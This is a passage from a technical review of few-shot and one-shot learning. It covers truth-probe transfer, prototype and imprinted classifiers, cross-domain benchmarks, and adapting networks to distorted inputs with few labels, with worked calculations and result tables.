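The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so a close link to transfer is unsurprising. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer between the paper's datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It can't predict transfer in advance, because fitting θ_B requires labels from the new dataset.

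Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred well among five types of truth, such as definitions, facts and logic. The probes reached only about 0.55 AUROC on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the data did well on every type, and the researchers concluded that a general truth direction exists.

That conclusion needs a stronger test, because a joint probe can succeed without any shared direction. Suppose correctness shows up only in feature 1 for trivia, only in feature 2 for mathematics and only in feature 3 for biology. The direction (1, 1, 1) then works on all three, although it is only the sum of three unrelated directions. Training on just trivia and mathematics gives (1, 1, 0), which is useless for biology. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up separately trained probes worked about as well as training one jointly,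 as expected if the subjects share no direction.

Leaving a domain out of training avoids the problem. When Ying and colleagues trained probes on four types of truth and tested them on sycophantic lies, the AUROC was 0.62 for the chat version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.74 for the version before chat training. They also erased the linear information about one type of truth from the features and refitted the probes. Probes for the other types still worked on their own data, and transferred to some types but not others. This is good evidence that the features contain several truth directions, some shared between a few types.

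### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The two explanations predict different results if the model, layer, token and number of training examples stay fixed:

1. Train and test a probe within the new dataset. If it fails despite enough examples, the features probably don't hold the answer in linear form, and neither explanation is needed.
2. Retrain the original probe on data where each topic, format and answer length is equally common among correct and wrong answers, much like balancing the backgrounds in Waterbirds. If this restores most of the transfer, the probe had learned a shortcut.
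3. If it doesn't, train on many balanced datasets but leave out the new one. Success suggests a shared direction that the original dataset was too narrow to reveal. Failure suggests that correctness lies along a different direction in the new data.

Removing the dataset's identity from the features is not enough to show what a probe detects. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) did this for a probe that distinguished three types of reasoning, and the probe's accuracy fell from 100% to chance. But each type came from its own dataset, so removing the dataset's identity also removed the label, and accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the probe had detected reasoning perfectly.

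Poulis and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, in which all the factual statements concern the locations of cities and true and false ones are equally common. A probe trained on statements that count cities in lists of two got an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five got 0.82. Topic can't explain that gap, which suggests different directions for the two list lengths, although the longer lists also change the format.

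## Learning a new class from one labelled example

Every repair so far has kept the list of classes fixed. A new class needs a new row in the last layer, and the simplest way to get one from a single labelled example involves no fitting:

1. Pass the labelled example through the frozen extractor to get its features.
2. Divide the feature vector by its length, so that it has length 1.
3. Store the result as the class's prototype. With several examples, average their normalised vectors and divide by the length again.
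4. For each new input, compute and normalise the features in the same way, and predict the class with the nearest prototype.

The labelled example should come from the same conditions as the later inputs, because a clean example is less useful for classifying distorted inputs, as the next section explains.

### Why prototypes are a last layer

For features r and a prototype m, the squared distance is

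|r − m|² = |r|² − 2m·r + |m|²

The term |r|² is the same for every class, so the nearest prototype m is the one with the highest value of 2m·r − |m|². A last layer with weights 2m and bias −|m|² computes this value for each class. Cao, Law and Fidler (2019) derive the same result for two classes in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning*.

The bias matters when prototypes differ in length. Suppose the prototypes are (1, 0) for class A and (0, 2) for class B, and an input has features (1, 1). Its squared distances to them are 1 and 2, so A is nearer. A also has the higher score, with 2 − 1 = 1 against 4 − 4 = 0 for B. Without the biases, the scores would be 2 for A and 4 for B, and the input would be assigned to B. Normalising the prototypes gives them all the same length, so the biases are equal and the nearest prototype is the one with the highest cosine similarity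 to the input.

Normalising usually helps a little. In *Scaling Laws for the Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-trained Image Classifiers*, Prato, Guiroy and colleagues (2021) trained networks on growing amounts of ImageNet and tested them on nine other datasets, with one example for each of five classes. They then estimated the error each network would approach with unlimited training images of the same kind. For three of the four networks, this error was about 2.5 points lower with cosine similarity than with plain distance; for the fourth, it was about 2 points higher. These differences are rough because they are extrapolated from five dataset sizes.

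### Adding the row to a trained network

A prototype may not be comparable with last-layer rows learned from thousands of images. *Low-Shot Learning with Imprinted Weights* (2017) introduced weight imprinting, which copies the new example's normalised features into the last layer as a new row. The method also normalises the old rows and drops the biases, so every score is a cosine similarity times a common scale. The new row works immediately, and fine-tuning can improve it.

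Giving the rows equal lengths doesn't always make them comparable. In many convolutional networks, most features are small and a few are large, while the trained weights follow a bell-shaped distribution. An imprinted row is distributed like the features, so it can resemble the features of almost any image more closely than the old rows do. *It's DONE* (Hosoda, Nishida and colleagues, 2022) shows a photograph of a ruddy turnstone, a shorebird, that a network with plain imprinting classifies as a sunflower for this reason.

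The DONE method leaves the old layer unchanged and changes the values in the new row. It first computes a set of typical weights by sorting all the old weights, dividing the list into as many equal groups as there are features, and taking the median of each group. It then replaces the largest feature with the largest typical weight, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. If the features are (0.2, 3.1, 0.0, 0.9) and the typical weights are 0.09, 0.02, −0.01 and −0.04, the new row is (−0.01, 0.09, −0.04, 0.02). The new bias is the median of the old biases.

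Hosoda and colleagues added eight classes to ImageNet networks, using ten examples of each. Plain imprinting then assigned 50% of ordinary ImageNet images to the new classes with a VGG-16 and 86% with a ResNet-50, while DONE assigned 1.8% and 8.0%. The two methods were about equally accurate on the new classes, so testing only on those classes would not reveal the difference.

A class can also have several prototypes, which may help when its members look very different from one another. *Robust Weight Imprinting* (2025) finds them by clustering each class's examples, which requires more than one labelled example per class, and reports gains in some settings with little data.

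### Fitting the rows by logistic regression

The main alternative is to fit all the rows together by minimising

Σ_i −log p_{y_i}(x_i) + (λ/2)‖W‖²

At the minimum, row c satisfies

w_c = (1/λ) Σ_i (1[y_i = c] − p_c(x_i)) r_i

where 1[y_i = c] is 1 if example i belongs to class c and 0 otherwise. If λ is very large, the weights are close to zero and every class gets probability 1/K. With one example per class, w_c is then proportional to r_c − r̄, where r̄ is the average of all the examples' features. Subtracting r̄ changes every class's score by the same amount, so with normalised features the prediction is the same as with prototypes. A smaller λ gives more weight to the examples that the classifier confuses, so the rows come to emphasise what separates similar classes.

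Logistic regression therefore includes prototypes as an extreme case, and λ sets how far the classifier moves away from them. Its disadvantage is that it also needs examples of the old classes, whereas imprinting needs only examples of the new class.

Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, studied frozen networks with small training sets. For one vision transformer, Singh and colleagues compared logistic regression with the nearest class average and with a trained layer that uses cosine similarity:

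| Classifier | ImageNet, ID | ImageNet, OOD | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, OOD | Camelyon, ID | Camelyon, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 59.0 | 21.5 | 26.4 | 20.0 | 73.9 | 69.7 |
| Nearest class average | 57.5 | 20.5 | 24.3 | 20.7 | 81.1 | 70.3 |
| Trained cosine layer | 48.6 | 21.1 | 17.7 | 14.6 | 83.6 | 75.7 |

No method scores highest in every case, and the nearest class average is never far behind logistic regression. But these scores are averages over training sets of different sizes. Only the smallest ImageNet set has one image for every class, and the Camelyon sets have at least 1,500 per class. The networks also had labelled examples of every class in the test, so the table compares ways of fitting a head rather than ways of adding a class to an existing head.

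### Why one example is fragile

A small calculation shows how much accuracy depends on the number of examples. Suppose the true averages of two classes are a distance D apart, and each example's features vary around its class average with independent normal noise of variance 1 in each of d dimensions. Each prototype is the average of k examples, without normalising. For a test input, let α be its squared distance to the wrong prototype minus its squared distance to the right one. The prediction is correct if α is positive. The mean of α is D², and its variance is

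4D²(1 + 1/k) + 8d/k + 4d/k²

The first term comes from noise along the line between the two classes. The second arises because the input's noise can happen to point the same way as the noise in a prototype, and the third because one prototype can happen to be noisier than the other. If α is roughly normal, the accuracy is the probability that a standard normal variable is below D² divided by the standard deviation of α. With D = 4 and d = 100, this gives:

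| Examples per class | Variance of α | D² / standard deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,328 | 0.44 | 67% |
| 5 | 252.8 | 1.01 | 84% |
| Exact averages | 64 | 2.00 | 98% |

The last row shows that the classes are easy to separate. With one example, the second and third terms contribute 1,200 of the total variance of 1,328, and both terms disappear when the prototypes are exact. Cao and colleagues prove an upper bound on the variance for more general noise. In this example the bound is 3,456, well above the actual variance, mainly because it doesn't account for both distances involving the same test input.

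More dimensions lower accuracy if each one adds the same amount of noise, but raise it if the total noise stays fixed. With the same noise per dimension, one example per class would give about 85% accuracy in 10 dimensions, as good as five examples in 100 dimensions. If the total noise variance instead stays at 100 but spreads over 400 dimensions, each dimension has a variance of 0.25 and one-shot accuracy rises from 67% to 81%, because random noise vectors are less likely to line up. This fits the theory of few-shot learning used in *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025), in which higher dimensionality lowers the error. *Demystification of Few-shot and One-shot Learning* (2021) likewise names high dimension and the geometry of the features as key conditions for one-shot learning.

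Real noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and it does the most harm along the line between the classes. Cao and colleagues try to remove the noisiest directions. They use the old classes, which have plenty of examples, to estimate which directions to remove, and keep those in which class averages differ a lot compared with the spread within each class. They tested this on prototypical networks, which train the extractor itself so that prototypes work well. In tests with five classes and one example of each, a network trained on tasks with ten examples per class reached 40.0% accuracy, compared with 48.9% for one trained on tasks with one example per class. Removing the noisy directions raised the first network's accuracy to 49.0%.

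Extra examples help most when there are few to begin with. For the network trained on single examples, a second example per class raised accuracy from 48.9% to 56.5%, while a tenth added only 0.5 points.

### How much the chosen photograph matters

Accuracy can also depend heavily on which photograph is used as the example. Hosoda and colleagues took eight classes that ImageNet lacks, such as "baby", "cloud" and "sunflower", and added them to a vision transformer one at a time. They repeated this for each class with 100 different training images, using one image each time. The median accuracy, averaged over the eight classes, was 56.5%, not far below the network's 65% on its original classes. But accuracy was 6% when the example was an unusual photograph of a baby.

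They don't consider this a serious problem, because a user would choose a representative image. That is reasonable when the user has many photographs to choose from, but not when only one exists, as with a rare disease or a newly discovered species. An image that looks typical to a person may also be atypical in the network's feature space.

One-shot accuracy also depends on the number of competing classes, so it is hard to interpret without that number. With EfficientNet, a convolutional network, DONE got 92.1% when it added one class at a time, far above the network's 69% on its original classes. Hosoda and colleagues suspect that the new row partly responded to anything unlike ImageNet, since the new images came from a different collection. When DONE added all eight classes at once, the network also had to tell them apart, and accuracy fell to 61.1%. The transformer got 51.8% with all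 eight classes added, but over 80% in a standard test with only five classes to choose from, where guessing gets 20%.

### Tests far from the pretraining data

Cross-domain benchmarks test one-shot learning on images unlike those used for pretraining. Researchers usually train a network on miniImageNet, a small part of ImageNet, then give it five new classes from, say, satellite images or chest X-rays.

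Much of the early work tested whether meta-learning helps. Meta-learning trains a network on thousands of small artificial tasks, each with a few labelled examples, so that it gets better at learning from few examples. Prototypical networks are one kind. In 2020, Guo and colleagues found that ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning did better than meta-learning when the domain changed, according to *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification via Adversarial Task Augmentation* (2021). *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Meta Fine-Tuning* (2020) found that meta-learning helped more on domains close to the training data, while simple fine-tuning worked better on distant ones such as chest X-rays. Those comparisons used at least five examples per class, so they are weak evidence about learning from a single example.

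The order then changed in *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification via Adversarial Task Augmentation*, which made the artificial tasks harder. Its meta-learned networks beat fine-tuning with one and with five examples. *Adversarial Feature Augmentation for Cross-domain Few-shot Classification* (2022) reported the same for another kind of augmentation. In *Meta-Album* (2023), a broader collection of datasets, fine-tuning narrowly beat prototypical networks in cross-domain tests with one example. Both papers that favour meta-learning tested their own methods, and the result seems to depend more on the training recipe than on a general advantage of either approach.

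### Using the unlabelled test images

If many test images arrive together, their arrangement can help to locate the classes. A method that uses them in this way is called transductive. Rahman, Rohan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Spectral Transductive Refinement for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification*, do this without changing the network:

1. Compute the features of the labelled examples and of all the unlabelled test images.
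2. Link each image to its 20 most similar images by cosine similarity, which gives a matrix A of link strengths.
3. Compute L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), where D is a diagonal matrix with each image's total link strength.
4. Describe each image by its entries in five eigenvectors of L, those with the smallest eigenvalues after the first. Images with many links between them get similar values.
5. Use the labelled examples in these new coordinates as prototypes, and assign each test image to the nearest.
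6. Recompute each prototype as the average of its labelled examples and the test images assigned to it, then reassign the test images. Do this twice.

The table shows one-shot accuracy with five classes, using a small ResNet trained only on miniImageNet. StyleAdv had the best average among the earlier methods in the comparison. It changes how the network is trained, and it classifies each test image separately.

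| Test images | StyleAdv | Spectral method |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| Cars | 34.6 | 43.5 |
| Places | 58.6 | 67.3 |
| Plants | 41.1 | 43.2 |
| Chest X-rays | 22.6 | 24.8 |
| Skin lesions | 34.0 | 28.9 |
| Satellite images | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Crop diseases | 74.1 | 79.6 |
| **Average** | 48.1 | 51.6 |

The spectral method has the highest one-shot average, but on skin lesions it does worse than all seven methods Rahman and colleagues compare it with. They explain that its first assignments on these images are poor, so step 6 averages many wrong images into the prototypes and makes the errors worse. On chest X-rays, no method scores more than five percentage points above the 20% expected from guessing.

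In a separate test with a ResNet-18 and five other datasets, repeating the assignments in step 6 raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 points with one example per class and 0.7 points with five. This fits the variance calculation, because extra images help most when the prototype is noisiest. Forcing each class to have two prototypes lowered one-shot accuracy on all five datasets.

The spectral method has an advantage over StyleAdv in this comparison because only it sees the other test images. Each batch also contained exactly 15 test images per class and none from any other class, which someone sorting real photographs can't count on. In *Causal Disentanglement and Cross-Modal Alignment for Enhanced Few-Shot Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid transductive methods because real test images may not arrive in batches at all. The spectral method is a reasonable choice for an existing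 archive of images, but not for a camera that has to classify each image as it arrives.

### One image per class under natural shifts

Singh and colleagues instead studied how well a classifier fitted on very few ordinary photographs handles shifted images of the same classes. They fitted heads on ImageNet photographs and tested them on five shifted sets, including sketches, artistic renditions and objects seen from odd angles.

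MSN, a vision transformer that learned from ImageNet images without labels, had a reported average out-of-distribution accuracy of 18.7% with one image per class, 24.2% with five and 25.6% with about 13. Four methods meant to improve robustness, including LP-FT, raised the one-image accuracy by 1.8 to 5.3 percentage points.

CLIP got 57.4% on the same shifted sets using only the class names. When Singh and colleagues instead fitted a new head to the few labelled images, its accuracy on those sets fell to 27.5%, averaged over the three training sizes. On the other two datasets, fitting a head to labelled images worked better than using the names. Accuracy rose only from 16.8% to 19.1% on iWildCam, but on Camelyon's tissue images from a new hospital it rose from 51.6%, about the same as guessing, to 77.3%.

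### Counting the class name as an example

One can also use both. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, treat the text embedding of a class name as a noisy observation of the class's average image. If images vary around that average with variance σ² and names with variance τ², the best estimate of the average from n images is

m = (n x̄ + κt) / (n + κ), with κ = σ²/τ²

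where x̄ is the average feature vector of the images and t is the embedding of the name. The name counts as κ extra images. If κ is 4, a single image gets a fifth of the weight and the name gets the rest, while with 16 images the name's share falls to a fifth.

Trying different values of κ on validation images gave 4 for CLIP and 8 for PE-Core-L, a newer network with image and text encoders. The value was only 1 for DINOv2 with a text encoder added afterwards, which matches names to images less well.

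Their classifier, TASP, is a logistic regression that uses the name twice, as a weighted training example and as the centre of the penalty, λ‖W − W₀‖². Here W₀ is the head made from the names, so the penalty pulls the weights towards W₀ instead of towards zero. The table gives average accuracy over 11 datasets:

| Features and method | Names only | 1 image | 8 images | 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
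| CLIP, linear probe without names | | 45.8 | 74.5 | 78.8 |
| CLIP, TASP | 65.3 | 71.1 | 78.8 | 81.4 |
| DINOv3, linear probe without names | | 62.0 | 83.1 | 86.2 |
| PE-Core-L, TASP | 83.8 | 87.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 |

With CLIP, a probe trained on one image per class without the class names scores about 19 points lower than using the names with no images. PE-Core-L has the best one-shot result here, 87.1%, but it reaches 83.8% with the names alone, so the image adds 3.3 points. Its one-shot result is therefore not comparable with those that use only images.

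Most of the improvement over earlier work comes from the features. Bensaid and colleagues ran ten earlier methods on the same PE-Core-L or combined features, and none did better than TASP. The best of them got 85.2% on PE-Core-L with one image. How the class name enters the classifier also makes little difference. Using it only as the centre of the penalty gives 87.2%, and using it only as a training example gives 85.9%. Bensaid and colleagues chose two settings using validation images from ten of the datasets, so the method used more than one label per class, but leaving out each dataset in turn when choosing the settings made no difference for PE-Core-L.

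They also tested the ImageNet classifiers on shifted images, though only with 16 images per class:

| Classifier | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R | Average of the four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, names only | 66.7 | 60.8 | 46.1 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 57.2 |
| CLIP, TASP | 72.1 | 64.1 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 75.0 | 58.5 |
| PE-Core-L, TASP | 84.7 | 78.2 | 71.0 | 88.1 | 93.9 | 82.8 |
| PE-Core-L with DINOv3, TASP | 84.8 | 77.8 | 69.7 | 86.2 | 93.3 | 81.8 |

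Using 16 ordinary photographs per class raised CLIP's accuracy by 5.4 points on ImageNet but by an average of only 1.3 points on the four shifted sets. Most of that 1.3-point gain came from ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet. Switching to PE-Core-L raised the shifted average by another 24.3 points. Adding DINOv3's features raised accuracy slightly on ImageNet but lowered it on all four shifted sets, so someone choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have picked the less robust option.

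### Whether the "new" classes were new

A class can be new to the last layer even if the extractor was trained on many images that contain it. When Hosoda and colleagues added a "baby" class to the vision transformer, the model labelled only two of 50,000 ImageNet images as babies. Both showed a baby, but their official label was "bathtub". ImageNet therefore contains pictures of babies, and the extractor may already have learned to represent them.

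Training a network on the test classes beforehand can raise its benchmark accuracy a lot. Rahman and colleagues got 87.6% on one-shot miniImageNet tasks with a ResNet-18 trained on all of ImageNet, which includes every miniImageNet class. The best published transductive method in their comparison got 73.9% with a ResNet-18 trained without the test classes. They warn that the two figures are not comparable, partly because of this difference in training.

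It is hard to know which classes a network trained on web data has already seen. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) argues that CLIP's pretraining probably included the classes in the usual tests. The researchers made CLIP unlearn certain classes so that they would be new to it, then retested 13 few-shot methods and found that the performance of all 13 changed significantly. Unlearning may be incomplete or damage other features, so they checked the procedure against CLIP models trained from scratch without some ImageNet classes.

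Bensaid and colleagues examined the pretraining data of the encoders they used. DINOv2's developers searched the web for images similar to the training images of nine of the 11 benchmark datasets, and removed near-copies of the test images. DINOv3's data came from a similar search, but its developers neither list the starting datasets nor document any removal of copies. Comparing DINOv3 with Web-SSL, which was trained without such a search, helps show how much the search matters. With 16 images per class, SigLIP, another image and text network, scored 85.0% alone, 86.9% with Web-SSL's features added and 88.3% with DINOv3's. Web-SSL therefore gave more than half of DINOv3's gain without the search, though it is also a larger network than the DINOv3 used here.

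Earlier exposure helps with a class that is common on the web, and the benchmark results may be a fair guide there. These results are probably too optimistic for an unreleased product or a newly described species. A better estimate for these comes from labelling a few dozen images of similarly obscure classes, adding each class from one image, and repeating the test with different example images.

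## Adapting to distorted inputs with one example per class

Suppose the last layer already has a row for every class, but the images now come from a new camera or through a dirty lens, and someone labels one distorted image of each class. From these examples, the network only has to learn how the distortion changed the inputs, which can take much less information than learning new classes.

The labelled examples can be used to change four parts of the network. The counts below are for a ResNet-50 with ten classes, and so ten labelled images. A channel is a feature that a convolutional network computes at every position in the image.

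| What changes | Numbers to set | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, replaced with new ones | 20,480 | Any change in the final features that keeps the classes apart |
| Last layer, refitted | 20,490 | The same, with more weight on what separates similar classes |
| Normalisation statistics | 212 or more | A shift or rescaling of each channel, at every depth |
| First block, tuned | About 216,000 | Changes in local patterns such as edges and textures |

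### Estimating the distortion instead of the classes

The previous section's calculation of one-shot variance used two classes whose averages are 4 units apart in 100 dimensions, with noise of variance 1 in each dimension. If class A's average is at 0 and class B's is at 4 on the line between them, the boundary is at 2. With exact prototypes and no distortion, accuracy is 98%.

If a distortion moves every input 2 units towards B, images of class A are centred on the boundary and half of them are misclassified. Images of class B are centred at 6, far from the boundary, and almost all are classified correctly. The average accuracy is about 75%.

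New prototypes made from one distorted example of each class do worse, with an accuracy of about 67%, the same as for one-shot learning without distortion. They move with the distortion, but each contains all the noise of its single example.

The same two examples can instead be used to estimate the displacement. If m_A and m_B are the exact clean prototypes and x_A and x_B the distorted examples, the estimate is

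δ = ½ [(x_A − m_A) + (x_B − m_B)]

We can subtract δ from each new input and classify the result with the old prototypes. Because δ averages two examples, its error has variance ½ in each dimension. The old prototypes differ only along the line between the classes, so only the error in that direction affects accuracy. In that direction, the corrected inputs have variance 1 + ½, and the boundary is 2 units from each class average. Accuracy is the probability that a standard normal variable is below 2/√1.5 = 1.63, or about 95%. By the formula in the previous section, new prototypes would need about 28 distorted examples per class to reach the same accuracy.

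The 95% is the mean accuracy over possible pairs of examples. For about one pair in twenty, the error along the line is at least 1.4 units, and accuracy is 86% or lower. Errors this large are less likely with more classes, because each class adds an example to the average.

For a linear last layer, this correction is a very restricted kind of last-layer retraining:

W(r(x) − δ) + b = W r(x) + (b − Wδ)

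Only the biases change. Refitting the whole last layer also requires estimating the weights, unless a strong penalty keeps them close to their old values.

The correction fails if the displacement differs too much between classes. Suppose the distortion leaves class B in place but moves class A 8 units, from 4 units on one side of B to 4 units on the other. The estimated displacement is about 4 units, and subtracting it puts each class on the other's old prototype, so accuracy falls to 5%, compared with 67% for new prototypes. The correction can still help when the difference is smaller. If class A moves 2 units towards B and B stays in place, the correction raises accuracy from 74% to 79%, while new prototypes get 55%.

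One example per class isn't enough to tell which case applies, because the noise in each example has a total length of about 10 units and hides a displacement of 2 units. Telling the cases apart requires more labelled images, at least for testing.

The correction also can't restore lost information. If the distortion shrinks the gap between the classes from 4 units to 1 and leaves the noise unchanged, even the best boundary classifies only 69% of inputs correctly.

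### Corrupted images that resemble one another

Real corruptions can move features far in a common direction. Wang (2026), in *Robust Generalized Category Discovery*, added severe noise to a quarter of the images in a CIFAR-100 pool and computed features with a frozen DINO network. Among the classes that had no labels, the nearest neighbour of every noisy image was another noisy image. A noisy image would have a noisy nearest neighbour 25% of the time by chance.

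Either a large shared displacement or noise that erased the differences between the classes would produce this pattern. The finding therefore shows that clean prototypes are unreliable for such images, but it doesn't establish that subtracting a displacement would fix the problem.

It also explains why the labelled examples should come from the same conditions as the images to be classified. In *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, Karania and Maul (2026) added strong noise to the labelled examples but not to the test images. With five classes and five examples of each, prototypes from the noisy examples reached 55.7% accuracy, compared with about 98% when everything was clean. Clean examples and a noisy camera give the reverse mismatch, but the two sets of features are just as far apart.

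### Adjusting the normalisation statistics

Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each channel z:

z_new = γ (z − μ)/σ + β

The network learns γ and β during training, and the layer stores running averages of the channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ. If a new camera raises a channel's mean from 0 to 3, the old μ leaves an offset of 3/σ in the normalised values. Replacing μ with the new mean removes the offset. This applies the same displacement correction inside the network, at every such layer. Replacing σ also corrects a change of scale.

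*Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (2016) introduced this replacement as AdaBN. It compared the statistics of two image collections in one network, found that the shift affected both shallow and deep layers, and concluded that changing only the output layer was not enough.

Later methods recompute the statistics from each batch of unlabelled test images. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) show in *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* that this works poorly when batches are small or the classes are unbalanced. If most images in a batch show cats, the batch mean reflects the features of cats as well as the effects of the camera. On VisDA, which tests how well models trained on computer-generated images adapt to real ones, one such method ended up assigning all images to one or a few classes.

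They use a few labelled images instead, and mix the old statistics (μ_s, σ_s) with those of the labelled images (μ_t, σ_t):

μ = η_s μ_s + η_t μ_t

σ = ρ_s σ_s + ρ_t σ_t

In this simplest form, each layer has only four coefficients to fit. A ResNet-50 has 53 such layers and needs 212 coefficients, compared with 53,120 parameters if one tunes the normalisation layers directly. The procedure has two stages:

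1. Give the new statistics a share v and the old ones a share 1 − v, the same in every layer. Try v = 0, 0.1, and so on up to 1, and keep the value with the lowest cross-entropy on the labelled images.
2. Starting from there, adjust all the coefficients separately by gradient descent for ten passes through the labelled images.

If a channel's mean was 0 in training and is 3 in the labelled images, v = 0.6 sets it to 1.8. A partial step makes sense because a few images give only a rough estimate of the new mean. The first stage can also yield v = 0, which leaves the network unchanged.

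Zhang and colleagues report that the method improves on the original network with as few as one labelled image per class. They keep the old last layer when there are fewer than five images per class, and replace it with class averages when there are five or more. This agrees with the worked example, where the old prototypes were worth keeping and the new ones were too noisy.

Four of their five classification datasets cover changes of artistic style, hospital, wildlife camera and photographic setting, and the fifth is VisDA. None isolates noise or blur, so the results are only indirect evidence about corruptions. In most experiments they used more than four coefficients per layer, adding a pair for each further direction in which the labelled images vary. With one image from each of VisDA's 12 classes, they used 26 coefficients per layer.

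The method needs stored statistics, which most vision transformers don't have. They use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and standard deviation afresh from each input.

### When a single image distorts the statistics

Updating the same statistics carelessly can ruin a network. In *One-Shot Domain Incremental Learning*, Esaki, Koide and Kutsuna (2024) studied how to extend an existing class to an unfamiliar kind of input using a single image, without losing accuracy on the old inputs. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without its trucks, then gave it one truck labelled "automobile". Each training batch contained 32 randomly rotated, cropped or stretched copies of the truck and 32 stored images from the original data. They stopped training once the network gave the truck a probability above 0.99 of being an "automobile".

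The one-truck figures are medians over ten different trucks, all of which the original network had misclassified:

| Network | Trucks called "automobile" | Original data |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 69.4 | 95.5 |
| Updated with 1,000 trucks | 94.1 | 94.2 |
| Updated with one truck | 57.7 | 49.4 |
| Updated with one truck, old statistics kept | 96.0 | 93.4 |

Ordinary training on one image of a truck made the network worse at recognising trucks and nearly halved its accuracy on everything else. Esaki and colleagues traced this to the batch-normalisation statistics. Half of each batch showed the same truck, so the running means moved towards that image, in a different direction for each truck they tried. The running variances fell because copies of one image vary little, whereas adding 1,000 different trucks raised them. Batch normalisation divides by the standard deviation, so when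 the variance is too low, the layer's outputs become too large.

The remedy is to use the old means and variances throughout training and afterwards, and never update them. Nothing else in the last row of the table differs from the row above. (The last row also beats the result with 1,000 trucks, but that run used different training settings and updated the statistics.)

Two established methods for preventing forgetting were much less effective. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, scored 59.6% on trucks and 46.5% on the original data. Gradient episodic memory, which blocks updates that would raise the loss on stored examples, scored 73.2% and 90.7%.

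On some datasets, keeping the old statistics lowers accuracy on the original data. In a test on satellite images, the researchers added an aeroplane to the class "airport". With the old statistics, accuracy on aeroplanes rose from 10.7% to 82.5%, compared with 42.5% with updated statistics, but accuracy on the original data fell from 95.8% to 89.1%.

The new inputs here are unfamiliar members of a class, not distorted images, and only one class receives an example. The cause still applies to any fine-tuning on a handful of images. It is consistent with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who also change the running statistics but use examples of every class and choose the size of each change by its effect on the labelled images. Ordinary training instead lets the statistics drift towards those of whatever is in the batch. Anyone fine-tuning a network of this type on a few images should therefore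 freeze the running statistics first or adjust them deliberately.

### Tuning the early layers

With more data, tuning only the first block worked better for corruptions than tuning any other single block. Lee and colleagues also tried it on CIFAR-10-C with as few as one labelled image per class, and tuning the early layers still helped on average across 14 corruptions. They show this in a plot without giving the numbers.

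Ten images can usefully adjust so many parameters probably because early layers respond to small local patterns, which noise or blur changes in much the same way in a frog as in a truck. Each image contains many such patterns, and they all provide information about the same distortion. A new row in the last layer, by contrast, depends mainly on the single image of its class.

However, the experiment used more than ten labels in total, because Lee and colleagues chose the learning rate and the stopping point using additional labelled images from the distorted data. Someone with only ten labelled images would have to set both in advance, perhaps by tuning them on artificially distorted clean images.

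*WISE-ATTA* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result for networks that adapt while in use and occasionally request image labels from a person. When each update used a single label, changing only the last layer was the most stable, and changing intermediate or deeper layers often did harm. The tests included ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

An update on a single labelled image can lower the loss simply by favouring that image's class for every input. Updating on one image of every class together makes this harder. Keeping updates stable is also a different aim from repairing the network. When Lee and colleagues deliberately damaged a network's first block, tuning the last layer gave only 33.7% accuracy, while tuning the first block gave 92.5%. It therefore seems better to collect an image of each class before updating the early layers than to update them after every label.

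### Adapting to single unlabelled images

Some methods adapt to a test image without any label. The one that Lee and colleagues ran on a stream of corrupted images, as described earlier, is called MEMO. It averages the predicted probabilities for several altered copies of an image into p̄ and changes the network to reduce the entropy

H = −Σ_c p̄_c log p̄_c

H is low only if the predictions for the copies are confident and agree. In the earlier results, the network kept its changes from one image to the next. The network can instead return to its original weights after each image, and only this version adapts to one image alone.

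| Layers updated | CIFAR-10-C, reset each time | CIFAR-10-C, changes kept | ImageNet-C, reset each time | ImageNet-C, changes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| All | 71.7 | 69.7 | 47.8 | 1.8 |
| First layer | 69.0 | 75.4 | 46.6 | 46.4 |
| First block (first two on CIFAR-10-C) | 69.0 | 75.3 | 46.7 | 49.0 |
| Last layer | 67.9 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |

When the network is reset after every image, updating all layers works best but gains only 1.3 points on ImageNet-C. One image seems to contain too little information for a larger gain.

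When the full network keeps its changes, it collapses on ImageNet-C, which Lee and colleagues attribute to distortion of the pretrained features. The objective makes collapse easy, because a network that confidently gives the same answer for every image has an entropy of almost zero. Freezing the later layers makes that state harder to reach.

A single unlabelled image can be enough if the distortion is simple. Sutskever, Jozefowicz and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Principled Unsupervised Learning*, took a model of what handwritten digits look like and showed it digits with black and white swapped. For each distorted image y, they searched for a clean digit x and a distortion with parameters θ that together explained it best:

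maximise P_θ(y | x) P(x) over x and θ

P(x) is high if x looks like a normal digit, and P_θ(y | x) is high if the distortion turns x into y. Once the search found x, the existing classifier could label it. The search started from scratch for each image and took 10,000 steps with five restarts. About 5% of the digits came out wrong.

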